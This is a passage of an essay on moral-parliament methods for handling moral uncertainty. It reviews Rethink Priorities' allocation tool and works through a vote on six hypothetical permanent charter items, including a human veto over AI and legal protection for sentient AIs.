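- The moral marketplace lets each worldview spend its own share of the budget.

The tool's Nash bargaining starts from the marketplace result and searches for changes that benefit the worldviews. Its disagreement point is therefore the same as Kaczmarek and colleagues', in which each party spends alone.

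### The healthcare parliament

Clatterbuck and colleagues give six worldviews equal numbers of seats in a parliament that has to divide a grant for fighting COVID-19 between five projects, all with the same scale. Besides Rule of Rescue, there is a Social Engineer who wants to transform healthcare for future societies, a Utilitarian, and a Libertarian who wants people to make their own medical decisions. The Capabilities worldview aims to give everyone the freedom and resources to flourish, and the sixth aims to redress past inequalities. The table below extends the antivirals calculation to all 30 combinations of worldview and project, with the scale set to 1.

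| Worldview | Air filtration in schools | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Capabilities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Libertarian | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Redress past inequalities | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
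| Total | 0.88 | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 1.21 |

Clatterbuck and colleagues first ran the parliament assuming that every pound does as much good as the last. In a later post, Rethink Priorities reran it with diminishing returns, so each extra pound given to a project does less good.

| Method | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Everything to vaccine research | Slightly more than half to the two vaccine projects |
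| Maximin | A very even split | More to antivirals |
| Approval voting | The two vaccine projects only | Most to the vaccine projects, some to the other three |
| Moral marketplace | Everything except mask mandates | Some money for mask mandates too |
| Borda voting | Vaccine outreach | Vaccine outreach |
| My Favourite Theory | No result, because no worldview has the most seats | – |

The recalculated scores reproduce several of these results. Vaccine research has the highest total, and vaccine outreach wins the Borda vote because no worldview ranks it below third. The exception is maximin, which on these scores would give about 64% to vaccine outreach, 21% to vaccine research and 15% to antivirals, far from an even split. The software may treat maximin in a way the paper doesn't explain.

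According to a footnote, only half of the voters approved of the allocation that won under approval voting, though no other allocation did better. Approval voting finds the most widely accepted option on the list, which isn't necessarily a consensus.

The win for vaccine research is even less secure. The Utilitarian gives full weight to almost everything, so its scores range from 0.25 to 0.67. The worldview focused on redressing past inequalities discounts something on most dimensions, and its scores range only from 0.05 to 0.10. Expected choiceworthiness adds these scores without rescaling them, so the Utilitarian has about nine times as much influence despite having the same number of seats. It's hard to see why a worldview should count for more because it gives weight to more things. If each worldview's scores are divided by their standard deviation, as MacAskill and colleagues recommend,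 vaccine outreach wins comfortably. The software therefore makes an intertheoretic comparison, but only as a side effect of how it multiplies the weights.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also changed the parliament's membership. Adding Social Engineers and Utilitarians shifted the allocations under nearly all the methods towards vaccine research. The shift was smaller under the bargaining methods, because they leave minority worldviews in control of part of the budget.

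The model also used the same six worldviews to allocate money among maternal health projects, some of which were close substitutes. A campaign against child marriage and a programme to keep girls in school scored similarly under most worldviews, with the campaign slightly ahead. With constant returns, the bargaining methods and expected choiceworthiness tended to fund only the slightly preferred project in each such pair. With diminishing returns, most methods divided the money almost evenly, so the small difference in scores had little effect.

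### The effective altruism parliament

Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to represent effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other kinds of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Rethink Priorities gave two-thirds of the seats to utilitarians, with a quarter of those seats going to negative utilitarianism, which values avoiding suffering but not creating pleasure.

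Filling the remaining third took more judgement. Egalitarianism received many delegates to represent people in the movement who focus on animals, although the survey question was about moral theories. The survey also did not record how uncertain each respondent was. The result is a rough model of the group's opinions.

This parliament divided a budget between nine projects: three on global health and poverty, three on animal welfare and three on global catastrophic risks.

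| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Projects against global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | All three areas, but surprisingly little to standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The delegates and their scores were the same each time, so all of the disagreement came from the method. Diminishing returns explain part of the spreading, but the researchers found the same general pattern without them. In a later question-and-answer session, a Rethink Priorities team member called the size of the differences "really striking".

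Some of these differences are built into the methods. Ranked-choice voting always funds a single project, while the marketplace lets every worldview fund something. Comparing ranked-choice voting with My Favourite Theory is more informative, because both can give all the money to one cause, yet the money went to different causes.

### The Cassandra Fund

One of the nine projects was the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary campaign to raise public awareness of existential threats so that governments pass safety laws. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than 10 times that of a shrimp welfare project. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, it still did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. It did not rank first under any worldview, and it ranked sixth under total utilitarianism.

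Rethink Priorities then made the project's scale ten times larger. Many more worldviews now strongly favoured the project, and so did expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but approval voting still didn't. The Nash bargaining result changed because the larger scale raised this project's scores without changing the others'.

A factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty about the Cassandra Fund's scale. That scale depends on how long the future will be, how many people will live in it, how happy they will be, and whether the fund deserves credit for all of the future it helped to save or only part of it. The researchers admit that they chose default scales that gave intuitive rankings. That is reasonable for a teaching tool, but it means that an intuitive result from the default settings isn't independent evidence.

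They also show that almost any project can win if its scale is set high enough. Artists Without Borders, their token humanistic project, can rank first under almost every worldview except negative utilitarianism. They conclude that, for the kinds of worldview popular in effective altruism, key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral uncertainty. This is a problem for a parliament on charter items, because the effects of a guarantee over millions of years are much harder to estimate than those of a campaign.

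### Changes since the first version

The first version had fixed lists of dimensions, projects and worldviews, though users could change the numbers in them. The customisable version lets users replace the lists by editing a spreadsheet, but they cannot replace the eight allocation methods. Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results* lists ready-made parliaments for healthcare, global health charities, animal species and movement building.

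The parliament for global health charities has only one dimension, the moral weight of different benefits. It starts from the weights used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. An income-focused worldview values increases in income ten times as highly as GiveWell does and leaves the other weights alone. Rethink Priorities reports that this raises the score of Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families, from 826 to 8,183. The gap between the worldview's best and worst charity becomes more than eight times the gap on GiveWell's own weights. Dividing the other weights by ten instead would express the same relative preference for income and produce the same ranking, but give the worldview much less influence under expected choiceworthiness.

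In a more straightforward result from the same parliament, expected choiceworthiness gives about 18% of the money to Heifer International when all the delegates use GiveWell's weights. Adding an equal number of delegates who count the suffering of farmed animals reduces that share, and maximin reduces it further. One would hope for this response to a new moral concern.

Rethink Priorities' movement-building parliament replaces moral theories with strategies, such as recruiting as many people as possible or concentrating on a small group devoted to AI safety. *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* declines to endorse the parliament's conclusions because the researchers had no reliable data for the projects' scales.

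In 2026, Rethink Priorities moved from hypothetical projects to real donations by launching a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses a related but more detailed model to divide donors' money between existing charitable funds. Its recommended split, last revised on 18 May 2026, draws on 14 worldviews. The model takes a weighted average of the recommendations of nine aggregation methods rather than relying on any single one. Averaging is a sensible response to such sharp disagreement, but someone still has to choose the methods and their weights. Marcus A. Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, acknowledges that he chose the methods himself and that his choice could in theory be biased.

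The new model separates effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and each worldview gives every period a weight between 0 and 1. In reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities confirmed that the results can be sensitive to whether the last period gets any weight. Almost all the expected value of preventing an existential catastrophe falls in that period. Including several worldviews that give it no weight limits the effect on the final split. The results would be more sensitive for a charter, since nearly all the effects of a permanent guarantee would also fall in the last period.

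The model also cuts the estimated cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by 40%, because advances in AI might make that work irrelevant. Davis chose this figure using his own judgement, after informally asking people who work on AI and on setting priorities. He reports that raising the cut to 90% would not move much more money to AI, because other parts of the model, such as attitudes to risk and diminishing returns, limit the effect of the cut.

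### The researchers' doubts

In the post introducing the tool, Rethink Priorities says its researchers often failed to agree on the numbers after many hours of discussion, even though the tool was mainly educational and little was at stake. Many worldviews and projects could plausibly have been given quite different numbers. If a small team that works together can't agree on what Kantianism implies for a list of charities, a wider group is unlikely to agree on what it implies for a permanent guarantee.

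Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking bioethicists independently what each worldview would recommend and checking how far their answers agree. In their own procedure, experts make these judgments and participants supply only their general values, which keeps participants' mistakes about medicine from affecting the result. However, the model may then recommend projects that the participants would oppose, and the researchers leave open whether to follow the model or the participants. The weights may also vary with the subject. Someone might give children priority in healthcare and adults priority in political rights, and a single set of weights can't represent both.

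The researchers doubt that deontology fits a tool that scores projects by their value. They also suspect that deontologists would behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament, and might, for example, refuse to trade votes on what they consider a violation of rights. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that an absolute prohibition shouldn't be just another subtraction from a project's score, and point to philosophical work that might help. Davis, too, thinks the 2026 model has not captured everything relevant about moral theories.

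### Entering a charter item as a project

A user could add a charter item to the customisable version. For example, to model a permanent guarantee that humans will keep control of AI systems, the user would add AI systems to the list of possible beneficiaries, set a weight for them under each worldview, and estimate how the guarantee's effects divide between humans and AI systems and between the present and the future.

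The model runs into difficulties when a project causes harm. In the healthcare parliament, mask mandates reduce autonomy, so Clatterbuck and colleagues give autonomy a share of −0.2, and general well-being gets 1.2 because the shares must add up to 1. The Utilitarian worldview gives well-being full weight and autonomy none, so it gives mask mandates a 20% bonus for reducing autonomy. Without the bonus, they would fall from second place to third in its ranking. The Libertarian worldview's result for this dimension is 1 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.04, so even the worldview most opposed to mask mandates scores them slightly above zero.

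Because shares must add up to 1, a worldview that gives full weight to every category also gets 1 on every dimension, however the benefits are divided. Its score always equals the project's scale, so it can't give a negative score to a project with a positive scale. Yet total utilitarians might well oppose a guarantee that they expected to harm a vast number of AI systems.

The tool lets users get around this by entering a project's benefits and harms as separate effects. As an invented example, suppose that human control benefits humans by 100 units, of which 10 go to people alive today, and harms future AI systems by 60. The item would score +40 under total utilitarianism and +10 under a person-affecting worldview that counts only living humans. If 30 of the humans' 100 units come from preventing suffering, and the AI systems' loss consists entirely of suffering, the item would score −30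 under a worldview that counts only suffering.

Entering the same item as a single effect gives the wrong person-affecting score. The item would have a scale of 40, with shares of 2.5 for humans and −1.5 for AI systems, and 0.25 for the present and 0.75 for the future. The score would then be 40 × 2.5 × 0.25 = 25 instead of 10, because multiplying the dimensions wrongly assumes that the benefits to each group are spread over time in the same way.

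Even if the scores are correct, the tool is designed to divide a budget, and a guarantee of permanent human control can't be divided. If the three worldviews have equal numbers of seats and "reject" is a second project with a score of zero, the moral marketplace gives two-thirds of the budget to adopting the guarantee and one-third to rejecting it. Such a split makes sense for donations, and Kaczmarek and colleagues note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But a guarantee covering two-thirds of AI systems would be a different option with its own effects, as would one that future generations could amend. The user would have to enter each separately.

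One could read the split as a lottery with a two-thirds chance of adoption. This has some theoretical support because Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of Nash bargaining also produces lotteries. But a lottery is much less attractive for an irreversible decision than for a donation, because a donor who draws the wrong charity this year can draw again next year.

The user would also need to switch off diminishing returns, which are on by default. They make a mixture look better than putting everything into one option, but half of a pass-or-fail guarantee may be worth nothing. A budget also makes projects compete for money, while a parliament could adopt all six charter items or none.

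Treating each of the 64 possible packages as a separate project solves the competition problem. Borda voting, ranked-choice voting and expected choiceworthiness with constant returns would then each choose a single package, barring ties. My Favourite Theory would do the same if one worldview had the most seats. The moral marketplace, Nash bargaining and maximin could still return a mixture of packages, such as 40% of one and 60% of another. For these methods, restricting the options to whole packages and calculating the result by hand would be simpler.

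## A worked vote on six charter items

Nobody appears to have published a moral-parliament simulation on permanent guarantees, so the scores in this worked vote are illustrative. They show what the rules produce from one set of numbers, and a defender of any of the five theories could dispute some of the scores.

The parliament has 100 delegates. The number after each theory's name is its number of seats, and no theory has a majority.

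| Charter item | Total utilitarian (30) | Suffering-focused (15) | Rights-based (25) | Person-affecting (20) | Perfectionist (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban on torture and extreme involuntary suffering for any sentient being | +3 | +10 | +8 | +4 | +2 |
| 2. No extermination or forced replacement of humanity | +2 | −3 | +8 | +10 | +5 |
| 3. Material minimum for every human | +1 | +2 | +5 | +8 | −1 |
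| 4. Legal protection for sentient AIs | +6 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 5. Permanent human veto over AI | −2 | −1 | +3 | +8 | −3 |
| 6. Permanent limit on space settlement | −10 | +10 | −4 | −2 | −6 |

A package's score is the sum of the scores of its items. Total utilitarians, for example, score items 1 to 3 together at 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Each theory's highest-scoring package therefore contains exactly the items that score above zero under that theory. Real guarantees would interact, which simple addition ignores. AI systems could do little with their legal protections (item 4) if humans could veto anything they did (item 5), so a total utilitarian would probably value the pair at less than 6 − 2 = 4.

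### Where the items and scores come from

The UN Convention against Torture already forbids officials to torture anyone under any circumstances, and many places have laws against cruelty to animals. Item 1 would combine these protections and extend them to every being that can suffer, including AI systems. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* discusses similar "basic negative rights" for AIs, which would protect them from the worst treatment without guaranteeing them a good life.

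All five theories favour item 1, but two of the scores look low. Total utilitarians count all suffering, but they give the item only +3 because they assume that extreme suffering would make up a small part of most futures. A total utilitarian who expected vast numbers of miserable digital minds should score it much higher. Perfectionists give it +2 because they think pain is bad only when it stops people from developing their abilities. Rights-based delegates give item 1 +8 and the material minimum only +5. Rethink Priorities makes a similar distinction in its Kantian worldview, where duties not to harm are much stronger than duties to help.

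For item 2, the closest existing law is the 1948 Genocide Convention, which protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups from deliberate destruction. It wasn't written with the replacement of the whole species in mind. More broadly, Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) suggests that a society on track for an excellent future, but still undecided about what that future should be, would want very low catastrophic risk whatever its final aims.

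Suffering-focused delegates might not count human survival among those universal aims. They score item 2 at −3 because guaranteeing that humanity continues also guarantees that some people continue to suffer. A delegate who thought humanity's replacements would be crueller could easily give it a positive score. Total utilitarians give the item only +2 because they don't care which species the happy beings belong to, so the guarantee helps only if the replacements would be fewer or less happy. Perfectionists give it +5 on the assumption that human science and art have a value that better machine science and art wouldn't replace, which some perfectionists would deny.

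*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing income if human labour loses most of its value. The closest to item 3 is universal basic services, under which the government would cover all basic needs, including food and housing. The alternatives are a universal basic income, a state fund that pays dividends to citizens, and giving citizens shares or other capital of their own. The paper recommends none of these options, but its main distinction, between receiving an income and owning capital, is important for a permanent guarantee. People who receive an income depend on the state's continued willingness to pay it, whereas people who own shares can vote them and keep their dividends even if the company moves abroad. The most extreme option would give citizens "kill switches" to shut down the machines they own, much as workers can go on strike.

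Trammell and Ho also warn against too much pessimism about ordinary welfare payments. Rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour the market doesn't value highly, and this need not end. The scores for item 3 assume that the guarantee works. Person-affecting delegates give it +8 because its benefits go to identifiable people. Total utilitarians give it only +1, since humans might be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives. Perfectionists give it −1 because they count the money as a loss to research and the arts. That score is one of the less well supported in the table, because poverty also stops many people from developing their talents.

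Salib and Goldstein make the closest proposal to item 4, but for a different purpose. They want the law to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs, as companies can, because they think this would make humans safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the AIs are sentient. In their model, humans and an AI with conflicting goals each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Both get 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

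Protecting AIs from the worst treatment can prevent this war in some versions of the model. Suppose the protection gives 1,500 points to an AI that obeys and leaves 3,500 to the humans who exploit it. The AI then prefers obeying to attacking (1,500 against 1,000), and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone (3,500 against 3,000). But if a lone attacker gets only 3,999 points, no split satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and that leaves the humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would trust such a promise, because every point the AIs gain comes from the humans' share. They prefer contracts because both parties to a trade can gain.

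The person-affecting score of −3 treats protection as a burden on humans and assumes that most of the AIs that would benefit don't exist yet. The score would be too low if item 4 included the right to trade. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, add that fines could deter AIs with property from dangerous conduct, because they would have something to lose.

The rights-based −1 is just as debatable. It fits a theory that bases rights on rational agency, since a law for sentient AIs would then protect the wrong group. A theory that bases rights on sentience would score the item far above zero. Perfectionists score it at −2 because it limits what people can do with AI in science and art, though an AI's own achievements might count too. The high scores from total utilitarians (+6) and suffering-focused delegates (+7) depend on how many digital beings there could be. In *What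 projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill thinks it very likely that almost all future beings will be digital, and that the first legal decisions about them could set a precedent.

Burnham's call for humans to "always retain control" is the real proposal closest to item 5. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails that Britain wants other countries to accept in a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The announcement doesn't specify who could step in or how. A power to step in when AI goes wrong is narrower than a veto over everything it does.

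Person-affecting delegates give item 5 their second-highest score, +8, because people alive today would be the first to suffer if humans lost control. Rights-based delegates value human self-government but subtract something for the claims that AI systems might have, which leaves their score at +3. Total utilitarians see the same early benefits but give the item −2 because they assume that over millions of years the veto would do more harm, by letting a small minority of beings overrule everyone else. Perfectionists (−3) dislike limiting all achievement to what humans are willing to approve. Suffering-focused delegates give it −1, but their score could be positive or negative, since humans might use a veto to stop AI from causing suffering or from relieving it.

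Item 6 goes further than the most similar proposal, MacAskill's suggestion to get countries to agree that the Outer Space Treaty clearly prohibits seizing and keeping resources in space. That would regulate ownership but allow settlement. The longer essay behind the suggestion, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), warns that its ideas aren't deeply vetted. MacAskill argues that space matters because one country or company could use the solar system's resources to become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and because almost all the resources that anyone can ever use lie beyond the solar system.

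The second reason explains the two most extreme scores for item 6. A permanent limit on settlement would prevent most of the happy lives that could ever exist, so total utilitarians give it −10. It would also prevent most of the suffering, so suffering-focused delegates give it +10. A total utilitarian might protest that the loss is thousands of times greater than the gain from banning torture, and that a scale ending at 10 hides this. Capping the scale keeps total utilitarianism from dominating any rule that adds up scores.

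The other scores for item 6 are smaller but no more certain. Rights-based delegates (−4) object to restricting people who want to settle elsewhere, although one could answer that nobody has a right to another star system. Perfectionists (−6) regret the discoveries that would never happen. Rethink Priorities' person-affecting worldview counts only people who exist now, so making the distant future more valuable wouldn't change its scores. Person-affecting delegates give the limit −2 because it would mean forgoing some raw materials and energy, but they should support it if they think it would stop one country from seizing power.

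### Results without vote trading

The table below shows what the parliament adopts under different voting rules when delegates vote sincerely and don't trade votes. Items 1 to 3 pass and item 6 fails under every rule, so the choice of rule affects only items 4 and 5, the two about AI.

| Rule | Items adopted |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each item | 1, 2, 3 |
| Maximin | 1, 2, 3 |
| My Favourite Theory | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
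| Ranked-choice voting on packages | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Largest bloc in a vote on packages | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Borda voting on packages | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Nash bargaining, if no deal means no charter | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Nash bargaining, if items 1 to 3 are already in force | 1, 2, 3 |

Because the scores add, majority voting and expected choiceworthiness can each be applied to one item at a time. In a majority vote, a delegate votes for an item if it scores above zero under their theory. Under expected choiceworthiness, an item is adopted if its credence-weighted score is above zero.

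| Item | Votes in favour | Credence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban on torture | 100 | 5.4 |
| 2. No extermination or replacement | 85 | 4.65 |
| 3. Material minimum | 90 | 3.35 |
| 4. Protection for sentient AIs | 45 | 1.8 |
| 5. Human veto over AI | 45 | 1.3 |
| 6. Limit on space settlement | 15 | −3.5 |

Items 4 and 5 each lose by 45 votes to 55, with no supporters in common. Total utilitarian and suffering-focused delegates want legal protection for AIs, while rights-based and person-affecting delegates want the human veto. The perfectionists oppose both, and their ten votes are enough to defeat each one.

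Both items pass under expected choiceworthiness because their supporters care more than their opponents do. On item 4, the supporters contribute 0.3 × 6 + 0.15 × 7 = 2.85, and the opponents subtract only 0.25 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.05. On item 5, the supporters contribute 2.35 and the opponents again subtract 1.05. Most of the support for making the human veto permanent, 1.6 of the 2.35, comes from the person-affecting delegates' score of +8.

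Under My Favourite Theory, the total utilitarians decide every item because they have the most seats. They adopt the four items they score above zero, including protection for sentient AIs, against the wishes of 55 delegates. A theory with a 70% chance of being wrong therefore determines a permanent charter. John (2025) argues in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* for sharing influence widely to guard against this danger of a mistaken moral theory winning and controlling everything.

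### Choosing a whole package

The other rules compare packages. Six of the 64 are serious contenders, and the table gives each theory's total score for each of them. The Nash product in the last column measures gains over a world with no charter.

| Items in the package | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Rights-based | Person-affecting | Perfectionist | Credence-weighted total | Nash product |
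|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 22 | 6 | 13.4 | 11.31 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 11.85 | 11.39 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 19 | 4 | 15.2 | 13.98 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 30 | 3 | 14.7 | 10.10 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 19 | 2 | 13.15 | 11.30 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 1 | 16.5 | 12.68 |

Maximin picks the package whose lowest score is highest. With items 1 to 3, the lowest score is 6, which total utilitarians and perfectionists share. Adding item 4 would lower the perfectionists' score to 4, and dropping item 3 would lower the total utilitarians' score to 5. No other package has a lowest score above 6. The rule ignores credences, so the perfectionists could keep item 4 out as easily with one delegate as with ten.

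Maximin also treats 6 points for a perfectionist as equal to 6 points for a total utilitarian, and so does expected choiceworthiness when it adds the scores. But perfectionists can get at most 7 points from any package, whereas person-affecting delegates can get up to 30. Rescaling every theory's scores so that its favourite package is worth 100 points makes both rules adopt items 1 to 4.

Votes on packages don't require a common scale, but they have difficulties of their own. If delegates simply vote for their favourite, four packages receive votes:

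- Items 1, 2, 3 and 5 get 45 votes, from the rights-based and person-affecting delegates.
- Items 1 to 4 get 30 votes, from the total utilitarians.
- Items 1, 3, 4 and 6 get 15 votes, from the suffering-focused delegates.
- Items 1 and 2 get 10 votes, from the perfectionists.

The largest bloc would therefore make the human veto permanent, although 55 delegates oppose it. My Favourite Option, which selects the option most likely to be permissible, gives the same result if each theory permits only its favourite package. If the parliament instead votes on each item separately, the winning package is items 1 to 3, which is nobody's favourite.

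Ranked-choice voting starts from the same first choices. It eliminates the perfectionists' package first, and their votes go to items 1 to 4, which they score at 4, one point higher than the package with the human veto. It then eliminates the suffering-focused package, whose 15 votes also go to items 1 to 4, which win by 55 votes to 45. If the perfectionists had scored the package with the veto a point or two higher than items 1 to 4, that package would have won instead.

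Borda voting produces a third result. Each delegate gives a package one point for every package their theory ranks below it and half a point for every package tied with it. Items 1 to 5 narrowly beat items 1 to 4, by 5,617.5 points to 5,547.5, because person-affecting delegates rank items 1 to 5 third out of 64 packages and items 1 to 4 only joint fourteenth.

Approval voting can't pick a single package without a demanding threshold for approval. If delegates approve every package that their theory ranks above no charter, 12 packages tie with all 100 votes, including the packages of items 1 to 3, items 1 to 4 and items 1 to 5.

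### Nash bargaining and the disagreement point

If the delegates get no charter when talks fail, every theory's disagreement point is 0 and its gain is its total score. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, the product for items 1 to 4 is

12^0.30 × 16^0.15 × 20^0.25 × 19^0.20 × 4^0.10 ≈ 13.98

which is the highest of all the packages that leave no theory worse off than having no charter. Only 15 of the 64 packages meet that condition, counting the empty one. None of them contains item 6, because limiting space settlement always leaves either the total utilitarians or the perfectionists below zero.

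Items 1 to 5 have a higher credence-weighted total than items 1 to 4 (16.5 against 15.2) but a lower Nash product. Adding the human veto (item 5) raises the person-affecting score from 19 to 27 and cuts the perfectionist score from 4 to 1. In a sum, the gain of 8 outweighs the loss of 3. But the Nash product depends on proportional changes, and the perfectionists would lose three-quarters of their gain from the charter. Even with a tenth of the seats, their loss cuts the product by about 13%, which the person-affecting and rights-based gains do not offset.

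Now suppose items 1 to 3 are already in force when the bargaining starts. The scores and credences are the same, but each theory's gains are measured from the points it already has, which are 6, 9, 21, 22 and 6 respectively.

| Change to items 1 to 3 | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Rights-based | Person-affecting | Perfectionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add item 4 | +6 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
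| Add item 5 | −2 | −1 | +3 | +8 | −3 |
| Add items 4 and 5 | +4 | +6 | +2 | +5 | −5 |
| Remove item 3 | −1 | −2 | −5 | −8 | +1 |

Every row has at least one negative number, so at least one theory rates each change below the current charter. The same is true of all the other possible changes, so the charter stays at items 1 to 3. Adopting items 4 and 5 together comes closest to passing, since only the perfectionists object, but in Nash bargaining a single objection blocks a change.

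The difference comes from what the opponents of item 4 lose if they refuse a deal. With no charter in force, perfectionists who refuse give up the 4 points they would get from items 1 to 4. They dislike protecting AIs, but not as much as they want the ban on extermination. Once they have that ban permanently, they lose nothing by refusing item 4 and would lose 2 points by accepting it.

A third disagreement point, each theory's worst available outcome, gives a third result. The worst charter for total utilitarians has only items 5 and 6 (−12), and the worst for perfectionists has items 3 to 6 (also −12). The lowest score is −4 for suffering-focused delegates and −5 for rights-based and person-affecting delegates. Measured from these outcomes, items 1 to 5 have a product of about 23.4, against 22.7 for items 1 to 4, so the human veto passes. Adding the veto now reduces the perfectionists'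 gain by less than a fifth, from 16 to 13, so their objection has much less force. Allowing lotteries between packages wouldn't change the result for any of these three disagreement points.

It would matter for a fourth. If failed talks led to a draw in which each theory's favourite package had a chance of winning equal to that theory's credence, no whole package would be acceptable to everyone. Person-affecting delegates would expect 21.65 points from the draw and only 19 from items 1 to 4. Perfectionists would expect 2.2 points from the draw and only 1 from items 1 to 5. The parliament would therefore have to leave at least one permanent guarantee to chance. For an indivisible charter, the draw is the nearest equivalent of the starting point in Rethink Priorities' software, where each worldview spends its own share of the budget.

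*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a paper comparing the Nash product with adding up scores, argues that specifying a disagreement point isn't a significant extra assumption, because anyone who can score all the proposals can also score doing nothing. In the charter vote, scoring the disagreement point is easy, but deciding which situation counts as doing nothing is hard, and the theories' scores can't settle it.

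The case for using no charter as the disagreement point is that no permanent guarantee exists today. But this requires the total utilitarian delegates to make an odd threat, that they would let a ban on torture fail, although they support it, because other delegates refused to protect sentient AIs. If the parliament can also vote on single items, the threat isn't credible, since anyone could call a vote after the talks failed and items 1 to 3 would pass. Items 1 to 3 are then the more realistic disagreement point. If permanent guarantees require unanimous agreement, no charter is more realistic, because any theory's delegates could block everything.

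The order of business could therefore decide whether sentient AIs get permanent protection. A parliament that negotiates the whole charter before any item takes effect adopts items 1 to 4, but one that adopts the three popular items before bargaining over AI does not adopt the fourth. Supporters of item 4 thus have a reason to delay the popular items until they have a deal, even though these include a torture ban that every delegate wants.

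## How the results change with the credences

A majority vote on each item depends only on the signs in the score table, not on the size of the scores. An item passes if the theories that score it above zero together hold more than 50 of the 100 seats. We can therefore work out exactly which credences would change the charter.

| Item | Passes if | Supporters' seats in the original parliament |
|---|---|---|
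| 1. Ban on torture | Always | 100 |
| 2. No extermination or replacement | Suffering-focused delegates have fewer than 50 seats | 85 |
| 3. Material minimum | Perfectionists have fewer than 50 | 90 |
| 4. Protection for sentient AIs | Total utilitarians and suffering-focused delegates together have more than 50 | 45 |
| 5. Human veto over AI | Rights-based and person-affecting delegates together have more than 50 | 45 |
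| 6. Limit on space settlement | Suffering-focused delegates have more than 50 | 15 |

Four items are far from their thresholds. Suffering-focused delegates would need 35 more seats to defeat the survival guarantee (item 2) and 36 more to pass the limit on space settlement. Perfectionists would need 40 more to defeat the material minimum.

The two AI items are much closer. Moving six points of credence from perfectionism to total utilitarianism would give sentient AIs permanent protection, and moving the same six points to rights-based ethics would make the human veto permanent instead. I doubt anyone knows their credences to within six points.

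The conditions also mean that, leaving aside exact ties, majority voting can produce only five of the 64 packages, whatever the credences. For example, items 4 and 5 can't both pass because they have no supporters in common, and items 2 and 6 can't both pass because one needs suffering-focused credence below 50% and the other needs it above 50%.

| Items adopted | When | Share of all possible credences |
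|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | Suffering-focused ethics has a majority | 6% |
| 1, 2 | Perfectionism has a majority | 6% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total utilitarianism and suffering-focused ethics have a joint majority, but suffering-focused ethics has none alone | 25% |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | Rights-based and person-affecting ethics have a joint majority | 31% |
| 1, 2, 3 | In all other cases | 31% |

The last column treats every way of dividing 100% credence among five theories as equally likely. A given theory then has more than half the credence in 1/16 of the cases, and a given pair together has more than half in 5/16. Real credences aren't random, so these figures only describe how much of the range of possible credences each charter covers.

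Expected choiceworthiness has different thresholds from majority voting because strong scores count for more. Suppose the person-affecting credence, p, changes while the credences in the other four theories stay in the same proportions. Those four theories give the human veto an average score of −0.375, so its credence-weighted score is 8p − 0.375(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 4.5%. The veto wins a majority only if p is above 27%.

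### Four other parliaments

The table below adds four parliaments to the original one. Two are based on surveys, one of effective altruists and one of professional philosophers. The other two are invented, one with rights-based ethics as the largest theory and one with a majority for suffering-focused ethics.

| Parliament | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Rights-based | Person-affecting | Perfectionist |
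|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Effective altruists | 50 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Rights-heavy | 20 | 10 | 35 | 25 | 10 |
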